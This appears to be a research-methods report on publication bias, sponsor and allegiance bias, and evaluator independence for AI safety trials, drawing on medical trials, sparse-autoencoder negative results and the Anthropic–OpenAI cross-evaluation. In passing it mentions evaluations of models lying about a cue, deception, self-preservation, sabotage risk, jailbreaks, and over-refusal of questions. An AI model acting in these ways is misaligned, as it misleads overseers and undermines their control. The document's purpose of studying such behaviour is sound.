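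Consistent mistakes are harder to exclude. In one setting, a star beside an answer option led the model to choose that option and then justify it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie but suggest that the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice, in which case the explanation was an honest mistake. A detector could learn to recognise such cases within one setting without learning anything about lying, and would then fail on other kinds of lie even if a general detector were possible.

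Hopkins and colleagues did not set an equivalence margin for the gap between trained and untrained detectors, so their result is not a formal demonstration of no useful effect. The result is still informative, because scores on new lies were far below those on familiar ones. As far as the labels can be trusted, the evidence shows that fine-tuning Gemma-3 on some types of lie gave it little advantage over prompting when detecting other types, but it does not show that lie detectors cannot generalise. Hopkins and colleagues limit their conclusion to supervised fine-tuning on model outputs. They updated only a small set of added weights, trained for at most five passes through the data, and did not test detectors that read a model's internal activations.

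## Publishing every result, including the failures

If Hopkins and colleagues had not published the result, other teams could not learn from the lie detectors that failed to generalise. Unpublished failures are hard to count because counting them requires a complete list of the studies that researchers began, and few fields keep one.

### How often failures go missing

American drug regulators do keep such a list. A company that wants a drug approved must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse them, and hand over the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) looked for a journal article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had reviewed.

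| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. In the 11 trials that the FDA counted as failures but the published articles presented as successes, the registered primary outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to an outcome with a better result.

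Unpublished trials and selective reporting in published ones both inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. By the FDA's figures, the drugs beat a placebo by 0.31 standard deviations across all 74 trials and by 0.37 across the published ones. The figures in the published articles put the benefit at 0.41. So unpublished trials account for about 0.06 of the inflation and selective reporting for about 0.04. Requiring every trial to be published would have removed only the first part.

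Wording can also hide a failure. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the same 74. Fifteen negative trials were published with their negative results intact, but five of those articles still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation that supports the first explanation. The researchers in that study never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results.

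Reporting has improved for newer antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Between the two groups of approvals, journals began to require registration and Congress made companies report results. These rules may have helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and 15 negative trials is a small sample. Five failed trials of one drug, vilazodone, never appeared in a journal, and the study lists no public registry number for any of them.

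Psychologists have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would explain some of the gap. But even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% would be supported, so 96% is hard to believe.

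### The evidence from AI research

The most direct measurement of reporting bias in AI research comes from a narrow field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, sampled 232 abstracts that reported a result. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

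McGreivy and Hakim also found 82 articles that compared the speed of machine learning with a conventional method, and 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. In 60 of the 76, the conventional method was a weak baseline, for example because the researchers had set it to be far more accurate than the machine learning method, which made it slower. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the conventional method was faster in seven.

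McGreivy and Hakim's best evidence of selective reporting comes from a second group of papers, which used physics-informed neural networks. This technique is popular, but specialists know it is slower than conventional methods at this kind of problem. Of the 60 papers in this group, only 5 compared speeds in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned relative speed anywhere. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage put the comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence rather than proof, since something else might explain the omissions.

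Nobody appears to have made a similar count for AI safety. The bias there may run in two directions. A team that has invented a fix wants it to work, while a team that studies dangerous behaviour may find it easier to publish evidence that a model schemes than evidence that it does not. Mellor, Corker and Whaley, in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, make the general point that the direction of the bias depends on what the publishing system rewards.

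### How registered reports work

A registered report goes through peer review twice. At the first stage, the researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. Under the Center for Open Science's rules, the journal can withdraw only if the data fail quality checks, the researchers depart from the protocol, or the write-up has unresolvable clarity problems. At the second stage, reviewers check the finished paper against the plan.

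With ordinary pre-registration, a journal can still reject a study because its result is dull. A registered report removes that risk, so researchers have much less reason to make a failure look better than it was. Reviewers can also object to a weak control or an unfair tuning budget while the team can still change it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis (2021)* argues that early feedback is worth more as the cost of computing rises. In a trial with 100 training runs, it could keep the team from wasting its whole budget.

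AI researchers have hardly used registered reports. In a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Gundersen reported that none of the 20 top-ranked AI journals offered them. He also found none on AI in *Royal Society Open Science*, which publishes both AI papers and registered reports. The column cites nothing later than 2019, so some journals may have changed their policies since.

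Despite its title, Gundersen's "The Case Against Registered Reports" goes through the possible objections to the format and rejects them. For example, he answers the claim that AI research is mostly theoretical by citing his earlier survey, in which 81% of the papers from top AI conferences were experimental. He concludes that he can't build a case against the format and that journals should offer it.

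He accepts that the format has limits. It suits only studies that test a hypothesis, and it is too slow for a researcher racing to publish a new idea. It also fits badly with AI conferences, where most of the field publishes, because they have one deadline a year and one round of review. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that a conference could promise a place at a later meeting. These limits matter less for a comparative trial than for most AI research, because a trial tests fixed hypotheses about existing methods. An open model is safer to test because it will still be available after the first review.

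### Where an AI safety team can publish a failure

| Route | What it takes | Accepts work before the results? | Main drawback for a comparative trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal that offers registered reports | Studies that test a stated hypothesis | Yes | None of the leading AI journals offered it when Gundersen looked |
| Negative-results workshop | Unexpected or negative results with a wider lesson | No | An unsurprising null result may not qualify |
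| Alignment Journal | At first, mainly conceptual and theoretical work | No | Most trials fall outside its initial scope |
| Laboratory's own blog | Whatever the laboratory chooses | No | No outside review, and no duty to publish |

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) lists the venues that welcomed negative results as of 2024. The workshop *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, held at the NeurIPS conference, was still active, and its 2023 edition dealt with failures of large general-purpose models. A second workshop covered language processing. An online journal dedicated to negative results had published little in recent years. Workshop themes change from year to year, so a team should read the current call for papers before relying on one. Karl and colleagues also observe that failures of well-known methods are easier to publish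 than failures of new ones, which favors teams testing published interventions over those reporting that their own new intervention failed.

AI safety researchers have also discussed a database for their own field, where teams would submit protocols in advance and a linked journal would guarantee to publish the results. It was meant to stop teams from repeating one another's failures, and eventually to let AI systems read thousands of small negative results that no person has time for. But the researcher who proposed it concluded that it was probably not worth it. Competent reviewers might have better things to do, and a failed attempt is weak evidence unless someone has checked that the team did the work properly. The proposal suggested small grants for writing up failures as a cheaper alternative, along with public support from well-known researchers.

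The Alignment Journal is a newer project, whose founders planned to take submissions from April 2026 at the earliest. It pays its reviewers, publishes their guide to each paper, and aims to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. It will consider empirical work that bears on its theoretical subjects, but at launch it had no plans to publish replications.

When the founders announced the journal, readers asked whether it would accept papers based on their design. One founder replied that theoretical work suffers less from publication bias than psychology does. He thought stopping selective reporting would require compulsory registration, which one journal couldn't impose alone because authors would go elsewhere. He also thought registration was too cumbersome for exploratory work, and feasible mainly for the later stages of medical trials or for a decisive experiment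 on a disputed question. Another reader suggested registered reports for expensive computational experiments.

These positions differ less than they appear to. A comparative trial of safety interventions is expensive and meant to settle a question, so it falls within the sceptic's exception. Mellor and colleagues support his caution about compulsion, arguing that researchers resist a requirement introduced before the practice is easy and normal. A journal could start by making registered reports optional, which would not drive anyone away.

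### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a failure in its own work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept people can recognise, and many had expected the technique to help them understand a model's internal reasoning.

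*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those the detectors had learned from, such as new jailbreaks. The team had reasoned that a detector built on a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. The detector did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the raw activations. Because of this and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being. The team did not think the findings suited a paper, so the results might have stayed inside the company without an informal way to publish them.

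*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of detection tasks, where simple baselines matched the autoencoders. The two studies are not fully independent, because two of the paper's five authors work on DeepMind's team or have published with it. The paper notes that few negative results about the technique had appeared until then. The lead researchers had published more favourable early findings a few months before, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative".

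Later work found a more basic problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore score well on the usual measure while missing nearly all the true features, at least in artificial data.

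Some researchers think the field has overreacted. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga objects to colleagues who say flatly that the technique doesn't work. The objection is fair with respect to the detection studies, and Kantamneni and colleagues themselves say autoencoders may be useful for other tasks. But the DeepMind team had to decide what to work on, and losing to a method that needed far fewer resources was enough to settle that. Other teams could take the result into account only because the post named the task and the winning method.

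### What the report of a trial must contain

Medical journals use a checklist called CONSORT to decide what the report of a randomised trial must include. The 2025 version has 30 items, and asks where readers can find the protocol, the analysis plan and the data. An extension published in 2019 covers trials with more than two arms. It asks researchers to state which comparisons they planned, report all of them, and say whether they corrected for multiple comparisons. CONSORT was not written for AI models, but its main requirements carry over:

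- The report covers every arm in the registration, including any that the team dropped or never managed to run.
- It gives the registered primary outcome for each arm, with the size of the effect and an interval, before any other outcome.
- It includes the log of departures from the plan.
- It gives the side effects of every arm, not only those of the winner.
- It links to the code, prompts, model answers and judge's scores, so that others can repeat the analysis.

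Eighteen of the 20 journals in Gundersen's survey encouraged authors to share code and data, but he found it hard to tell which papers had done so. A team that promises to share them can check that it has released everything needed by having someone outside the team rerun the analysis from the public files before publication.

The next table shows how the chatbot developer might report a hypothetical trial comparing six arms with her current instruction. Her equivalence margin is five points, and she accepts a drop of at most five points in valid corrections.

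| Arm | Training runs planned / scored | Correct answers abandoned | Difference from control in points (95% interval) | Valid corrections accepted | Harmless requests refused | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current instruction (control) | None | 30% | | 80% | 3% | |
| Sham training | 10 / 10 | 29% | −1 (−4 to 2) | 80% | 3% | No useful effect |
| Synthetic data | 10 / 10 | 18% | −12 (−16 to −8) | 61% | 3% | Works, but fails the limit on corrections |
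| Pinpoint tuning | 10 / 9 | 22% | −8 (−12 to −4) | 78% | 4% | Success |
| Preference training | 10 / 10 | 26% | −4 (−10 to 2) | 79% | 3% | Inconclusive |
| Persona training | 10 / 4 | 34% | +4 (−4 to 12) | 70% | 9% | Dropped early under the registered rule |
| Output filter | None | 30% | 0 (−1 to 1) | 80% | 3% | Not tested, since it changed only 2 of 1,000 replies |

The filter has the narrowest interval, and without the last column it would look like the firmest null result in the trial. Readers also need to know what happened to the tenth run of pinpoint tuning. If it crashed, the developer can count it as a run with no improvement to show how much the crash matters. This lowers the average reduction from 8 points to about 7.

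Failures from before the trial also belong in the report. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes that publishers could require authors to include all the negative results that led to a positive one, and allow extra pages for them. The six wordings and two recipes from the developer's pilot can go in an online appendix with almost no extra work.

Lee distinguishes three kinds of failed attempt: sound experiments that found no effect, experiments with a flawed method, and cases where nobody can tell whether the method was flawed or there was no effect to find. The first kind is almost always worth publishing, and the second only when others are likely to make the same mistake. He warns that publishing many careless reports could be worse than publishing none. His larger claim, that language models trained on published failures would judge research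 better, is still untested. A team running a registered trial doesn't have to decide which results to publish, because it has already promised to report every arm.

### Reasons to withhold a result

The best reason to withhold details is security. Attackers can learn from a report which jailbreak gets past a filter. But the team can usually publish the failure rate without the prompts that worked, and share those prompts with the developer and with researchers who agree to keep them secure. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. A safety trial could adopt a similar delay. Some weaknesses in models have no known fix, which might justify withholding the prompts for longer.

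Missing results can reveal sensitive information, which is a problem for both registration and the proposed database. If a team announces a trial and then says nothing, outsiders may guess that it found something dangerous. If sensitive studies never enter the database, the gaps could show a newcomer where to look. The proposal answers the second worry by arguing that the same reasoning would count against any clear map of the field. The first worry is more practical, but a team can commit to a plan without announcing it, because the Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years.

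Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold results. A company may not want rivals to learn about an unreleased model or an unpublished training method, but the team can give the model a code name, describe the method in general terms, and release the remaining details when the product comes out. Readers won't be able to repeat the trial until then, and the team should state this in the report. A company can easily cite confidentiality when it is only embarrassed by a poor result, which does not justify secrecy.

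The most common obstacle for small teams is the effort of writing up the result. A full paper about a fix that failed can take weeks to write and do little for a career, and Lee concedes that a publishing system nobody uses would solve nothing. DeepMind's post shows that a short, informal account can still be useful. A team that has registered its trial can write a better account with little extra work, because it already has the methods section, the table of results and the list of deviations.

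The team needs to set limits on any publication delay before it knows the results. The registration can name the longest permitted delay, the kinds of detail that can be withheld, and a person outside the company who decides on extensions. If the developer can extend the delay alone, it can effectively veto publication. During the delay, the results table can keep a row for the withheld arm, with the reason and the release date, so that readers don't mistake a seven-arm trial for a six-arm one.

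## How the evaluator's independence affects credibility

The chatbot developer could register her plan, publish every arm and still bias the trial towards the fix she hopes will win. A trial involves dozens of judgement calls, and someone who wants a particular result tends to find the choices that favour it reasonable. She may want that result because she invented the fix or has already told her manager that it works, even if she has no money at stake.

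### How an interest gets into an honest trial

When drug companies compare their own product with a rival's, the sponsor's drug usually wins. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, masked the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotics. They then asked two doctors, who did not know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, the doctors chose the drug that turned out to be the sponsor's. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

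Heres and colleagues then read the full reports, looking for choices that could have helped the sponsor. Choosing the dose of a rival drug is much like tuning a rival safety intervention. By the mid-1990s, studies had put the best daily dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg and found that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while some competitors allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which left out its most effective dose, 20 mg. Many trials used doses from the manufacturer's package insert, which a company could cite to defend its choice. A developer who runs a rival intervention at its published settings can likewise say she followed the paper, even if she spent a week finding the best settings for her own.

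The choice of comparator can also favour a new intervention. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs were first compared with it, and few reports state whether the trial excluded patients who had not responded to it before. Including them would make risperidone look worse. The developer would have the same problem if she built her test from users' complaints, because every complaint is a case where her current instruction failed.

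Companies could also choose among outcomes. When patients drop out of a trial, researchers can carry forward those patients' last scores or count only the patients who stayed. In at least one trial, the first method showed no significant difference, and the report emphasized the second. In some trials, two drugs counted as equivalent if the new one achieved just over 60% of the older one's effect.

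Early stopping and selective release can also happen without dishonesty. A developer who believes in her fix will take a good interim result as confirmation and a bad one as a sign that she needs more training runs. If the trial fails, she may decide that it was a pilot, fix what she thinks went wrong, and publish only the second attempt.

Heres and colleagues found most of these biases subtle and caution that nobody has proved the biases changed the results. A company might also win often because it pays for trials it has good reason to expect to win.

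### What sponsorship does in medicine

The broadest evidence on funding comes from a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in industry-funded studies.

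| Feature | Industry-funded ÷ other (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not graded in the abstract |
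| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 | Not graded in the abstract |

If 50% of studies without industry funding had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of industry-funded studies did. The evidence on harms is too limited to support a conclusion in either direction.

Lundh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the bias using standard checks of trial quality. Industry-funded studies did no worse on randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and they did better on blinding, so the bias must enter through choices that these checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways Lundh's team thinks the bias could arise, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. A safety trial could likewise satisfy every item on a reporting checklist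 and still have compared the favoured intervention with a weak alternative.

The pattern holds in recent trials and outside drug research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a survey of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others.

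Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, so some of these gaps may reflect real differences between products. There is no comparable count for AI safety interventions, so medicine is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The effect could be smaller in AI, because a failed trial can keep a drug off the market, while few companies would lose a product over a failed fix for sycophancy. Outsiders can also rerun a trial on an open model. But the effect could also be larger, because AI researchers can easily make many attempts before the one they report, and no regulator holds their original plans and data. The company that invents a fix often tests it and sells the model that contains it.

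### Attachment without money

Psychotherapy researchers have studied the inventor's attachment to a method, which they call *allegiance*. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. It compared trials in which an author had developed the therapy, or had trained or supervised the therapists, with trials in which no author had such a tie. It expressed the difference as a ratio of odds, where 1 means the tie made no difference and a higher number means the therapy looked better when the tie existed.

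The ratio was 1.31 overall (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66). It was 2.39 where an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, but that figure comes from only six meta-analyses and has an interval of 1.15 to 4.99. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the therapy did better in trials whose authors had no tie to it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the ratio was 1.07, which could easily be due to chance.

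Inventors may deliver their own therapy better, in which case the larger effect is real but depends on the inventor being present. Dragioti and colleagues found no sign of an allegiance effect in trials that had checked whether therapists delivered the treatment properly (ratio 0.99), and a ratio of 1.54 in trials that hadn't. The intervals around these ratios overlap, so this is only weak evidence that checking removes the effect. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that researchers may also prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked. It cites a meta-analysis by Munder and colleagues of 79 direct comparisons, in which allegiance was more strongly associated with the outcome when the study was methodologically weak.

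*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and most people who favour their own method are not trying to cheat. The paper suggests letting supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own arm. In a safety trial, each inventor could tune their own intervention under the same budget, so that every arm has an enthusiast behind it, and someone else could run the final test.

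### What a reader should believe

Suppose that 20% of the fixes people propose for sycophancy really work. A trial has 80% power to detect one that works and a 5% chance of a false success with one that doesn't. After a reported success, the chance that the fix works is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.16}{0.20} = 80\%$$

Out of every 1,000 fixes, 200 work, and the trial passes 160 of them. It also passes 40 of the 800 that don't work, so 160 of the 200 fixes it passes work.

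Now suppose the evaluator measures five independent outcomes and reports only the best. A useless fix has a $1 - 0.95^5$, or 22.6%, chance of passing at least one of the five tests. The number of false successes rises from 40 to 181, and the reader's confidence falls to

$$\frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.80 \times 0.226} \approx 47\%$$

This calculation simplifies by keeping power at 80%, even though a fix that works also gets five chances to pass. If the fix improved all five outcomes and each test had 80% power, it would almost always pass at least one, and confidence would be about 52%. If it improved only one outcome, confidence would be about 48%. In practice the outcomes would also be correlated, so testing all five would reduce confidence by less.

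The next table applies the same arithmetic to other kinds of trial. Power is 80% except where the table gives another figure.

| What the evaluator does | Useless fixes that pass | Confidence after a reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one outcome, named in advance | 5% | 80% |
| Checks the results five times and stops at the first success | 14% | 59% |
| Reports the best of five outcomes | 23% | 47% |
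| Tests five outcomes at a 1% threshold, with the trial enlarged to keep its power | 4.9% | 80% |
| Tests five outcomes at a 1% threshold without enlarging the trial (power 59%) | 4.9% | 75% |
| Picks the best of five outcomes, then has to repeat the success on that outcome with new training runs and prompts (power 64%) | 1.1% | 93% |

The same evaluator can restore the original 80% by registering one primary outcome, or by using the stricter threshold and increasing the sample by about half. Requiring the success to be repeated raises the figure above 80%, but misses more of the fixes that work. Readers must be able to confirm that the evaluator took these steps, which requires a dated registration and the results for every outcome.

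These safeguards don't protect against a weak comparator or a competing intervention that hasn't been tuned. If such choices let 30% of useless fixes pass, the reader's confidence falls to 40%. Registering a weak comparator in advance doesn't make it stronger. Someone who doesn't share the evaluator's interest has to object to it before the trial starts.

A reader who knows only that an interested party ran the trial could use the Cochrane ratio as a rough discount. If the interested party reports 27% more successes than the 200 in the example, and all the extra ones are false, then 160 of the 254 reported successes are real, and the reader's confidence in any one of them is 63%. This discount is too large if interested parties tend to test better fixes. The ratio also comes from studies with many different success rates and may not apply where successes are rare.

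If a developer tests one fix five times and publishes only the best trial, the calculation is the same as for five outcomes. If she tests five different fixes once each and publishes only the successes, a reader can still be 80% confident in each published success, but can't tell which fixes to avoid. A failure reported by a developer is usually at least as credible as one reported by an outsider, because the developer hoped for a success, unless the failed arm belongs to a rival.

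### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluators as able to use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests and continue their work over time. For a trial, it helps to ask separately who pays, who chooses the test, who controls access to the model, who controls the analysis, and who decides what to publish.

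| Arrangement | Money | Choice of test | Access to the model | Analysis | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run trial | Developer | Developer | Full | Developer | Developer |
| Anthropic and OpenAI exchange, 2025 | Each company pays its own staff | The testing company | Public interface, with some safeguards relaxed | The testing company | The testing company, after sharing results |
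| Paid contractor | Developer | Usually agreed with the developer | Set by contract | Contractor | Contract may require consent for confidential details |
| Embedded evaluator | Developer or the evaluator's own funds | Agreed with the developer | Some or most internal material | Evaluator | Evaluator, subject to redactions or sometimes approval |
| Government institute | Government | Institute | Depends on the developer's cooperation | Institute | Institute, within its agreements |
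| Outsider without special access | Grants or own funds | Outsider | Public products and open models | Outsider | Outsider |

Each column addresses a different source of bias. Whoever controls the test chooses which comparator an intervention has to beat, whoever controls the analysis chooses which outcome to emphasize, and a right to publish prevents selective release. Money can influence all of these indirectly, because an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

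A company can keep control of a safety analysis but let outsiders criticise it in public. Anthropic staff wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which judged the risk of catastrophic misbehaviour by the company's models to be very low, and published it with an internal review and an independent one by the nonprofit METR. Such criticism is more useful if the company says in advance what would prove its conclusions wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) looked for such statements in developers' reports on chemical and biological risks and found none.

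The same organisation can appear in different rows of the table. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's work on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers, and its work on DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. Readers should therefore judge the arrangement for each trial rather than rely on the evaluator's name.

Government institutes depend on developers for access to closed models, though not for money. They can also depend on one another. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten institutes, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data and shared credit for one report, but there is no record that it ran a model. An institute in that position can't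 easily check the result. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects, and those that controlled their design but not their computing and model access were never more than partly independent. The sample is small and the evidence comes from public documents, but organisers of a multi-site safety trial could avoid the problem by making sure every site can run at least the control and one intervention.

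Outsiders without special access have the most freedom but the least information. They can run a full comparative trial on open models, including fine-tuning, but can test a closed model only through the access its developer gives the public.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. The tests compared models rather than interventions, but they show how unequal tuning arises unintentionally.

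Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, ran Anthropic's tests on four OpenAI models and two Claude models. In the largest test, an agent built on Claude staged about 1,250 conversations with each model, and a Claude judge scored them, usually without seeing which model it was scoring. But the software surrounding the models had been built for Claude and passed tool calls as plain text, while OpenAI's models are built to use a dedicated mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations, often claiming to use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues warned that this problem complicated the results on deception and self-preservation, and they declined to make precise numerical comparisons.

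OpenAI's tests had a bias, probably in the other direction. OpenAI (2025) tested whether models keep following a developer's instructions when a user tries to talk them out of it. Its testers found attacks by probing OpenAI's own models, then replayed them on Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did very well, slightly better than o3, but nobody had searched for the attacks that would work best on Claude. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the exercise was not a like-for-like comparison.

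Anthropic and OpenAI each reported some findings that favoured the other. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better overall, though it was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more mistakes. Findings against a tester's interest deserve extra weight. Still, a competitor is not a neutral evaluator, because it may gain from a rival's poor result or go easy on a rival that will be testing its own models in return. The companies could have removed most of the technical unfairness by running one agreed set of tests and each setting up its own models.

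### Contractors and embedded evaluators

A paid contractor brings an outside perspective, but the client usually writes the contract terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but an evaluator may need information the company considers secret to support a finding.

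In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Several appointments followed within about two months, on different terms.

Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By mid-October Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access. A security consultant quoted in Global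 Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) doubted that METR's six researchers could do more than sample the company's work.

Publication has caused the most disagreement. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own conclusions and what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

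On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company assessing four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

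These publication rights are stronger than those many contractors have. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that access to selected models, data and staff falls short of what Altman promised. The rule about conversations could matter if staff are reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their explanation.

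In a comparative trial, an embedded evaluator could check that the developer tuned each intervention equally and didn't discard earlier attempts, which no outsider can do. The agreements made public so far are for inspecting a company's models and practices, and there is no mention of a trial of competing interventions in any of the accounts.

### What happens after a finding

Companies and governments may not act even on a credible finding. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, searched 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in them, 211 concerned a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, and 179 of these met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific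 and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

The study counts a response only if the company documented a specific change and credited the finding for it. Companies may have fixed some of the problems quietly, so the 86% measures how often the public can see a response, not how often companies ignore a warning. A developer who commissions an outside trial can remedy this by publishing, before the results arrive, what she will do if a fix passes or fails.

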